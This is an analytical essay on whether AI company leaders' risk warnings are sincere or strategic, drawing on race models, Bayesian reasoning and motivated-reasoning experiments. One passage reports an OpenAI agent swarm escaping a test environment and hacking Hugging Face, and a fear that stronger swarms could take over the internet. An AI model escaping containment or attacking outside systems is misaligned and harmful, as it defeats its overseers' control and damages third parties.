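# Why it is hard to tell whether AI executives' warnings about risk are sincere or strategic

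## What have AI executives said about the risk, and what are the two readings?

Since 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly warned that their technology could cause catastrophes, including human extinction, and have asked governments to regulate it. They have also kept building more capable models and raising money to do so. Some people who follow the industry think the warnings are sincere, while others think executives make them because they are good for business.

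Most of the companies in the dispute are frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models of their time. They are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. The dispute also involves Nvidia, whose chips much of the industry uses to train its models.

### The warnings of 2023

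On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee and asked Congress to regulate his own industry. He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke a company's licence if it broke safety standards.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement for people in the field to sign. The signers said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). They included Altman, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, headed the list. LeCun,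 then at Meta, did not sign.

The statement was easy to sign because signers did not have to say how AI might kill people, how likely this was, what should be done about it or who should do it. An open letter in March 2023 had gone further and called for a six-month moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musk signed that letter. No moratorium followed, and he launched xAI that July.

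Also in July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised at the White House to test models before release, share information about risks, guard their models against theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. These commitments were voluntary, so a company could drop them. Altman had already shown some ambivalence about binding rules, which carry legal penalties. DW noted that although he had called for regulation, he had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's draft AI law, then partly withdrew the threat.

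### September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow how fast it makes models more capable. He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to do a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he thought this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, that summer a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

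He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
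- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

None of this means that training stops. Amodei also explained that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, the year he signed the extinction statement, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and nobody would have known how to use the extra time. This is a coherent reason for warning of extinction and building anyway, but it is also convenient for someone building an AI company. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers the time they need "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Readers will take that phrase as reassurance or as a confession, depending on what they already think of him.

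Amodei's rivals responded within hours. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators on the same terms. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces his post in full. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis, by then chief scientist of Google's parent Alphabet, thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished, as The Business Times (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The idea had circulated for months. Anthropic had called for a slowdown or suspension in early June, and Altman had suggested a voluntary slowdown in late July, according to *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (Gulf News). Amodei's essay came days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned over the risk.

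Not every executive joined in. Abril (2026), in *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia’s urges acceleration*, reported that within the week the head of Nvidia was urging the industry to speed up. Any account of why executives warn about risk also has to explain why some don't.

Critics pointed to the companies' financial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares on the stock market. The Yonhap correspondent 권 (2026), in *앞에선 AI속도조절 한목소리…뒤에선 'IPO·주도권' 복잡한 셈법*, explained how a slowdown might help them. If all the leading companies slowed down together, each would save part of the enormous cost of training new models while still earning money from the models already on sale. Profits would rise, and the accounts that a company must show to investors before a listing would look better. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business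 models than AI models*, also attributed the call for a slowdown to commercial interests. But a slowdown could just as easily put investors off. The Business Times asked how markets that had risen on the promise of rapid progress would react to the idea of slowing down, and nobody could have known the answer on 12 September.

Altman then ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given the safety concerns, according to Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Anthropic went public on 19 November and closed its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

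### The two readings

The *sincere reading* is that an executive advocates action on AI risk because they believe the risk is real and serious. The *strategic reading* is that the executive advocates it because doing so benefits them or their company, whatever they believe. The essayist Scott Alexander, among others, defends the sincere reading. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and still chairs the president's science and technology council, told the companies in September to stop pretending their motives were altruistic.

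The words "whatever he or she believes" mean that the strategic reading can be true even if the executive is not lying. An executive may be very worried about AI and still speak up only when a rule would hurt a competitor. One way to separate the two readings, at least in thought, is to imagine removing either the benefit or the belief. Belief is enough to explain the warnings if they would continue without the benefit, and interest is enough if they would continue without the belief. For some executives both may be true, and then there is no single true motive.

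People who hold the strategic reading usually tell one of three stories about where the benefit lies.

The oldest strategic reading is that warning of danger advertises the product. When the extinction statement came out, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in a comment to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the most careful version of this argument. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. Buyers would presumably expect such a technology to handle ordinary office work too.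 Coxon had insisted that the fear inside the companies was not a marketing stunt. Serazio does not accuse him of lying, but answers that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not".

Those last three words limit what the argument can prove. Serazio describes how a warning benefits the seller, which leaves open why the seller gave it. A locksmith who warns the neighbourhood about burglars will sell more locks whether he is frightened, greedy or both. Unlike the locksmith, Amodei is warning about his own product, and an AI company that does this attracts legislators and protesters as well as investors. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic listed, more than a hundred people stood outside its headquarters demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement.

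A second account is that the warnings are a distraction. Baker argued that talk of hypothetical extinction draws the public and regulators away from harm that AI companies do now, through biased systems, badly paid labour, data taken without permission and heavy use of energy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. The disagreement depends on whether attention is scarce, so that time a senator spends on extinction is taken from issues such as labour practices. That may be so, but the warnings could distract senators in this way even if every signer were sincere.

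The third story is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. A licence costs roughly the same in lawyers, testing and paperwork for any applicant, so a large company can easily afford an expense that could put a start-up out of business. Altman's 2023 proposal was an obvious target for this charge. In the 2026 version, which 권 reports, companies that keep their models closed use safety to justify rules against newcomers, freely downloadable models and Chinese competitors. Sacks went further. He did not object to a slowdown itself, because, he said, the companies were the frontier and could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected a waiver of competition law "so you can form a cartel" and a government approval process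 in place of ordinary product liability. Yet an executive who sincerely feared a race would also ask for coordination, because a company that slows down alone mostly gives up its place to a competitor.

Critics often offer the three stories together, though they fit together badly. An executive seeking capture wants a rule soon, while one seeking distraction wants legislators to think about the distant future and leave today's products alone. Advertising needs no rule at all. If a company fought every binding rule proposed in any legislature, that would be strong evidence against capture but would not affect the advertising story. A critic who switches stories as the evidence changes makes the strategic reading very hard to refute, and therefore weaker.

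### Four questions

Much of the quarrel comes from treating four questions as one:

1. Does the executive believe the warning?
2. Does that belief cause the advocacy?
3. Is the rule that the executive proposes a good one?
4. Is the risk real?

One person can give different answers to these questions, and some do. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the extinction statement a form of bluffing, but told Popular Science of its signers, "They mean well. Most of them." He accepted that they believed the warning but did not take their advocacy at face value. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. These researchers distrust the company because they think the risk is real. Sacks was sceptical on nearly every count, saying within a few days that the motive is not altruistic,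 that an approval process is worse than liability, and, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". He may be right about all three, but showing that one is true would not establish the others.

People can weigh approval against liability without knowing Altman's motives, because whether an executive is self-interested or frightened doesn't determine whether the rule he proposes is good. Liability makes a company pay after it has done harm, so it deters only harm that a court can trace and that the company survives to pay for. Approval comes before the harm, but it causes delay and favors the companies that can best afford the process.

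Executives' motives are even weaker evidence of whether the risk is real. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and within a decade the mathematician Norbert Wiener was warning that people might be unable to stop machines that pursued their own objectives, according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Neither had a financial stake in an AI company. Their arguments, and Bengio's, would be just as strong if every executive were cynical, and executives who are sincere could still be mistaken. Experts have reached no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is.

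An executive's motive affects how much their statement counts as evidence. A statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would have said something else if the facts were different. If Amodei would have announced a dangerous acceleration whatever he saw inside Anthropic, his announcement is no evidence of one, but it counts for a good deal if he made it because of what he saw, since he has access to unreleased models and internal results that outsiders cannot see. Even then, it is one informed opinion, and the head of Nvidia, who is also informed, wants the industry to go faster.

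Executives' sincerity also affects how far their promises can be trusted. Someone who made a safety commitment out of fear has more reason to keep it when it becomes expensive than someone who made it for publicity. The White House promises of 2023 carried no penalties, so their worth depended largely on the motives of the people who made them. Embedded evaluators would make those motives somewhat less important, because an outsider with an employee's access can check whether a company has done what its chief executive said it would. But the public would then have to trust the evaluator, and Sacks has already questioned the independence of METR, the nonprofit that Amodei gave as his example.

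## Why do both readings predict warnings, racing and selective support for rules?

Most heads of frontier developers have warned of catastrophe, raced competitors to build more capable models, and supported some rules for AI while resisting others. The sincere and strategic readings both predict all three. When two explanations predict the same behaviour, observing it cannot show which is correct, a problem called *observational equivalence*. The equivalence here is only rough, because an act is often slightly more likely under one reading than the other.

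### Warnings

Someone who thinks a technology might kill a great many people has an obvious reason to say so, and many people who don't run AI companies think this about AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. It would be strange if no AI executives agreed with them. The survey makes it more likely that executives believe their warnings, but it cannot show that they give warnings because of that belief.

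The warnings might also serve as advertising, a distraction or a step towards regulatory capture. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, experts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight, just when they needed investors' money. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, but a company that gains from regulation would also have had reason to do so.

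Self-interest does not always favour warnings, though. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, so a company that warns of them could annoy the government it has to deal with. The head of Nvidia urges the industry to speed up, even though he too has an enormous financial stake in AI.

Agreement among the companies also does little to show which reading is right. On 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. They might have done this because they see the same danger in their laboratories, or because none of them wants to be the one that looks reckless.

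### Selective support for rules

Executives who ask for regulation tend to ask for rules on the most capable models and to resist broader or stricter ones. A sincere belief that only the largest models are dangerous would easily explain this. If they fear that AI will escape human control, a rule covering every developer would burden thousands of firms whose models could not escape it.

Economists have proposed a similar policy for different reasons. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the market for the best models tends towards monopoly because training a leading model is very expensive, while serving one more customer is cheap. Competition would then do little to discipline the leading companies, so they want regulators to hold the most capable models to standards of quality, including safety. For less advanced models, where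 competition is intense, they see less need for competition authorities to intervene, although some regulation would remain. Neither author took money from a company with a stake in the question, though the Brookings Institution, which published the paper, has Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon among its donors.

Vipra and Korinek also warn that a concentrated market may produce more regulatory capture, which fits the strategic reading. Suppose a rule costs every company $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and half of revenue for one that takes in $10 million. The large company might welcome the rule even if it made nobody safer.

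Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a particular technology often end up favouring large companies. A few such companies gain enough from favourable wording to lobby hard for it, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it. He quotes the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson relies on history and economic theory, and does not measure what AI rules cost companies of different sizes.

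The argument about costs is weaker for the rules that AI executives most often support. If a rule applies only to the most capable models, the company with $10 million in revenue pays nothing, so any advantage must be for some large companies over others. Karpf (2026) says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei has consistently called for regulation, but only the sort that gives Anthropic an edge. In Karpf's view, Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already carries out, so only its rivals would have to change what they do.

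That may well be an advantage. But a company that believed a safeguard was necessary would presumably adopt it before asking others to do the same. No company could be judged sincere if it were faulted both for adopting a safeguard before recommending it and for recommending one it hadn't adopted.

Executives' objections to freely downloadable models are just as ambiguous. Vipra and Korinek note that such models reduce market concentration and increase the risk of accidents and abuse. An executive who sells access to a closed model therefore has both a public-spirited and a selfish reason to object to downloadable ones.

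### Racing

Racing doesn't rule out the sincere reading, although it looks like better evidence against it, since anyone who thought a technology might kill everyone would seem unlikely to hurry to build it. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, reasonably argues that at some point a warning has to lead a company to do something differently, but economists and philosophers who model races have found that people who fully understand a danger may still race towards it.

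*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

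Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε:

- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ.
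- The team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain from cutting more equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least as large as *en*. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 67% for three. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the probability falls to zero.

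Everyone in this model knows exactly how dangerous the race is, and nobody wants a disaster. They still skimp on safety because each would rather risk a disaster than lose. So an executive's decision to race does not show that they think the risk is small.

The model also shows why racing reveals little about motive. A team might have an enmity of 1 because it expects its rival to set up a tyranny, or because it cannot bear to lose the market. The formula gives the same level of safety in both cases.

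People seem to behave somewhat like this in experiments, though the stakes there are far lower than in real AI development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants' attitudes to risk alone could not explain this pattern.

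*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers an explanation for why an executive would ask for a slowdown that depends on the other companies, as Amodei did in September, instead of slowing down alone. When a lab speeds up, it keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner, including a better chance of beating its rivals, but bears only part of the danger it adds. Every lab therefore goes faster than the labs would collectively choose.

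Gan illustrates this with three labs moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| What the labs do | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race, and take 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 57% |
| A common rule slows all three, and they take 69 months | 6% |

A lab that slows down alone reduces risk by only 27% as much as the common rule does, partly because its rivals maintain most of their former speed. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and chose a strength of competition that would make the labs race. The figures therefore illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

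On this account, a frightened executive could reasonably call for a common rule and keep racing until there is one. But the labs in Gan's model are entirely selfish. They fear a catastrophe only because it would destroy their business, and he defines the common rule as the one that maximises their combined payoff, so they would want it too. Calling for a rule while racing is the behaviour that looks most like conscientious frustration, but a profit-seeking company would also choose it if it thought the danger was real.

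Theorists disagree about whether stronger fear would slow a company down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that face a common disaster if their capabilities outpace safety. Both firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high enough. In between, either outcome can be stable, so two executives with the same beliefs might race in one industry and slow down in another.

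In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the risk of catastrophe does not affect the decision to race, because everyone bears the loss whoever finishes first. Whether the risk gives a company reason not to race seems to depend on whether its own speed changes that risk. If the company thinks it does, racing is harder to reconcile with a professed belief in very high risk than in moderate risk.

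### The race to the top

In these models the teams are already in the race, whereas the heads of Anthropic had to decide whether to enter it. Amodei knew the problem well. Alexander quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then at OpenAI, hoped that the growing number of organisations working on AI could be made to cooperate, four years before he helped found Anthropic.

Amodei (2026) gives his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI, and that a careful company can change how its competitors behave. It can publish safety techniques for others to copy and attract talented people whom its rivals also want. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".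 If it works, Anthropic's existence makes the world safer.

Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other in this way. Within hours of Amodei's announcement, Altman promised to admit outside evaluators. But Amodei concedes that a company has more influence when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. His argument supports roughly what an ambitious founder would want to do anyway, which is to build an excellent product and stay ahead. The safety practices also help with hiring.

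Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10% if a careless company leads the field alone, but 7% if a careful company enters and takes the lead. Someone who sincerely fears a catastrophe should then found the careful company, and would look just like someone who founded it to get rich.

Suppose the new company also makes everyone hurry, which raises the probability to 12%. The sincere believer should then stay out, because the company would make the world more dangerous even if its models were safer than its rival's.

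A founder who cared only about money would enter in both cases. To learn anything from the decision to enter, an observer would have to know which case was real, and that depends on what would have happened if the company had never existed, which nobody can observe.

The limited evidence is mixed. Adding a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67% in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and from 53% to 75% in Gan's. But the new team in each model is no more careful than the others, so both models leave out the benefit that Amodei is counting on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports the pessimistic version of the example, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

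Amodei also argues that if democratic countries do not build AI, authoritarian ones will build it first. But Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that companies invoke competition with China to escape oversight, and that no lead lasts long enough to justify the danger. He points out that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If leads are that short, a careful company that takes the lead may not keep it long enough to do much good.

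Some people share Amodei's fear but reject his conclusion. Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he calls for companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. They differ mainly over how long it will take to learn to control very capable AI. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, while Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce it.

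But Lifland would also resume development if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, though as slowly as possible without losing. So someone with no models to sell can endorse building dangerous AI under some conditions.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal motives

What people do depends on their beliefs and their goals together. An executive who weighs up the consequences will build if

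(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* < *G*

where *p*₁ is the probability of catastrophe if the company builds, *p*₀ is the probability if it does not, *L* is how bad the executive considers a catastrophe, and *G* is how much good they expect from building. That good may be their own wealth or other people's health. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he gives the medical benefits of AI great weight.

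In the first version of the example, the company lowers the risk by three percentage points, so the executive builds even if *G* is zero. In the second, the company raises the risk by two points, so the executive builds only if they think the harm from a catastrophe would be less than fifty times the benefits.

An outsider who sees the company build a model learns only that the inequality holds for this executive. It might hold because the executive thinks the company makes the world safer, expects enormous benefits, or does not care much about strangers. Watching the company build more models does not show which reason applies.

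The problem goes beyond AI companies. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues, as its title indicates, that choosing the simplest explanation of what people do is not enough to recover their preferences if they act irrationally. An observer has to guess at their mistakes as well. An executive who builds in the 12% case may be greedy, or may sincerely mistake it for the 7% case.

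### How much the three behaviours should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much such ambiguous observations are worth. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 1 means the observation doesn't help us choose between the explanations, however striking it is.

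For the calculation, suppose that every executive is either sincere or strategic, never both, and that an observer starts with even odds. The probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Observation | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the executive is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 50% |
| Warns of catastrophe | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 53% |
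| Races | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 49% |
| Supports rules selectively | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 45% |

Warnings are slight evidence of sincerity, because some strategic executives would do better to keep quiet. Racing is slight evidence against it, because a few sincere executives would resign or never join the race. After all three observations, the observer's estimate of the probability that an executive is sincere has fallen only from 50% to about 45%.

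The observer's starting point matters far more than the evidence. Someone who began with a 20% chance that the executive was sincere would end at 17%, while someone who began at 80% would end at 77%. Karpf noticed that Amodei's admirers will read his September essay as responsible and his detractors will read it as hucksterism. Both groups could be reasoning sensibly from different starting points.

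A single observation of another kind could shift the observer's estimate more than all of these. Suppose the executive does something that a sincere person would do with probability 0.3 and a strategic one with probability 0.05, such as accepting a loss that only a believer would think worthwhile. The likelihood ratio is 6, so an observer who had put the probability of sincerity at 45% would raise it to about 83%. The act is strong evidence even though most sincere executives would not do it, because a strategic one is six times less likely to.

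The same arithmetic applies to a critic who can explain either outcome. An executive either warns or does not, so the probabilities the critic assigns to the two must add up to 1. If the critic calls a warning advertising but would have called silence a cover-up, they have to divide the probability between the two, and cannot treat whichever one happens as strong confirmation of their view.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the observations are independent once the executive's type is fixed. Sincere executives who warn must be as likely to race as sincere executives who do not, and the same must hold among strategic ones. This is doubtful, because a sincere person who is frightened enough to warn the public may also be more reluctant to build. If the probability that such a person races is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the observer's estimate after the three observations is 38%.

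Counting the same thing twice is a worse mistake. Suppose a company releases ten models, and a critic treats each release as a new instance of racing. Starting from even odds and multiplying by 0.84 for each release, the critic puts the chance of sincerity at 15%. But if all ten releases follow from one decision to build, they amount to one observation, and the right answer is 46%. Admirers would make the same mistake if they counted two announcements of one sacrifice as two sacrifices, which would put the chance at 97% when the evidence supports only 83%.

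## Can an executive believe a warning because believing it is convenient?

The calculations above treated every executive as either sincere or strategic, but real people can be in between. An executive may believe a warning, repeat it to friends and lose sleep over it, yet have formed or kept that belief partly because it is convenient, without noticing that influence. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*.

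An executive who believes a warning partly because believing it is convenient isn't lying. They advocate because of what they believe, as the sincere reading requires. But the benefit to them helped cause the belief, so the strategic reading is also partly true.

### How people reach the conclusions they want

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews a large body of psychological research and proposes that people reach a conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would "persuade a dispassionate observer".

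People who want to believe something build the case for it from memory. A student who wants to believe that she will do well may recall more of her past successes than her failures, and may work out a theory of why her personality suits academic work. Everything she remembers may be true. She doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind, so she feels objective. People usually give up a conclusion when the evidence against it is strong, however much they wanted it, so the bias has the most effect where evidence is thin or mixed.

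A wish to be accurate, by contrast, tends to make people think harder. In some of the experiments Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others were less biased, but only if they learned they would have to do so before they saw the evidence.

Psychologists faced a similar problem of observational equivalence when they studied whether people believe what they want to believe. In the 1970s critics pointed out that people might reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions plausible, not because they wanted them to be true. Someone who has usually succeeded, for example, has good reason to expect success. Both explanations fitted every experiment, and some theorists thought the dispute could not be resolved. Researchers can get around this by randomly assigning people a stake in a particular conclusion. If two groups start out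 alike and then come to believe different things, the stake must have caused the difference.

### Three experiments

In one series of experiments, students negotiated over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same 27 pages of material from a real case. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge with the same material had awarded, and could earn money or marks for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560. Plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants' (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997, *Creating Convergence*).

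A 1995 version varied when the students learned which side they were on. Some knew before they read the papers, and others found out only after they had made their guesses. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains the hypothesis that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate later. Pairs who knew their sides before reading settled less often, as predicted. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction. They counted this as a successful replication, although one of their statistical analyses favoured there being no effect.

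Babcock and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the bias. They asked about half of 49 pairs of business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. In those pairs, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by about $4,700 on average, and 96% settled. In the other pairs, the gap was about $21,800, and 65% settled. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because the people who were told expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

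Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Deception and self-deception* (2019) studied what people believe about their own ability. The researchers gave 288 people an intelligence test and put them in groups of four. Half the participants then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the meetings, everyone privately stated how likely they thought they were to be in the top two, and honest answers paid best.

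Exactly half of the participants were in the top two, so unbiased answers should have averaged about 50%. People who knew nothing about the meetings averaged 57.8%, while those preparing to persuade someone averaged 62.0%. That difference loses statistical significance if one extreme answer is left out, but a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference (54.4% against 60.8%).

The extra confidence also helped participants. They received unreliable feedback on their scores, so some became more confident by luck. Each additional percentage point of confidence raised the rating they received from the people they met by about a third of a point. A person who really believes in their own ability is more persuasive, which gives them a reason to believe in it.

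Debaters are closer to executives because they argue about public questions and care about winning. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where organisers randomly decide who argues for or against a motion. The 19 motions covered topics such as geoengineering and the regulation of big technology companies. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, then estimated the probability that certain factual claims were true, and could win money for accuracy.

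After fifteen minutes, debaters on average gave a claim that helped their side a probability about 7 percentage points higher than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side of the motion would win in rooms where they were not speaking. After an hour of hearing each other's arguments, the gap was about 5 points for factual claims and 8 points for their side's chances. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters showed roughly half as much bias about facts as the others, but just as much about their side's chances.

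The two opposing sides were seven points apart, so each had moved only about half that far. A motivated belief can also be correct. The claims were true about as often as they were false, and some debaters drew the side that the facts supported, so their bias moved them toward the truth.

### From students to executives

Researchers cannot randomly assign interests to the heads of AI companies, who choose their side, argue for it for years, and may stand to gain billions. Their bias might therefore be much larger than the debaters', but no experiment here shows how bias grows with time or money, and Schwardmann and colleagues could follow their debaters only until the next day.

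We might also expect less bias outside the laboratory, because the average effect among debaters was about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. The effect varied widely by topic. On a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average. These experiments are better evidence that self-interest can bias an executive's beliefs than of how much it does.

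Professional experience does not seem to reliably protect against this bias. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that experienced trial lawyers and negotiators of teachers' contracts may have the same bias as the students. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes it in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students, note that earlier research had found it in lawyers too. Schwardmann and colleagues mention a study in which managers misremembered feedback on their performance in ways that kept them overconfident.

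A finding about expert witnesses is closer to the AI case because it concerns estimates of danger. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settling lawsuits, reports that psychological experts given the same facts assign higher risk scores when they believe the prosecution has hired them. So a professional's interest can raise an estimate of risk as well as lower it.

Feedback might correct a bias, but AI executives get very little of it on their estimates of catastrophic risk. Babcock and colleagues doubted that even people who went to trial repeatedly would learn much, because a disappointed litigant can always blame an unfair judge. A chief executive finds out fairly quickly whether a product sells, but nobody finds out whether the probability of catastrophe was 7% or 12%.

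### Dangerous, and safest in our hands

For an AI company that presents itself as careful, the most convenient belief is that AI is dangerous but safest in the company's own hands. Its leaders would have little reason to spend money on safety or claim that their caution mattered if they thought AI was harmless, and they would have to stop building it if they thought it was certain to cause a catastrophe no matter who built it.

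The inequality in the previous section can hold even when neither *p*₁, the risk if the company builds, nor *p*₀, the risk if it does not, is small. This belief can therefore be both frightening and comfortable. An executive who puts *p*₁ at 25% and *p*₀ at 27% holds an alarming view of AI, but also has an excellent reason to keep building it, since by that estimate building lowers the risk.

Motivated reasoning could therefore leave the executive's fear of AI intact and bias only their estimate of the difference between these two numbers. Nobody can observe that difference, so an intelligent person can argue plausibly that it is positive or negative. The bias needn't be large. If the company makes no difference and the risk is 10% either way, an executive who puts *p*₁ at 9% will conclude that building makes the world safer. In odds, that error is about as large as the shift among the debaters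 on each side.

Each experiment resembles a different part of this belief. Believing that one's own company is more careful than its rivals is a judgement of relative ability, like the estimates that rose when people expected to persuade someone. Judgements about which rules would be fair resemble those in the lawsuit experiment. An executive who makes the same argument to investors, recruits and legislators is in something like the debaters' position, but has had far longer than their 15 minutes to prepare.

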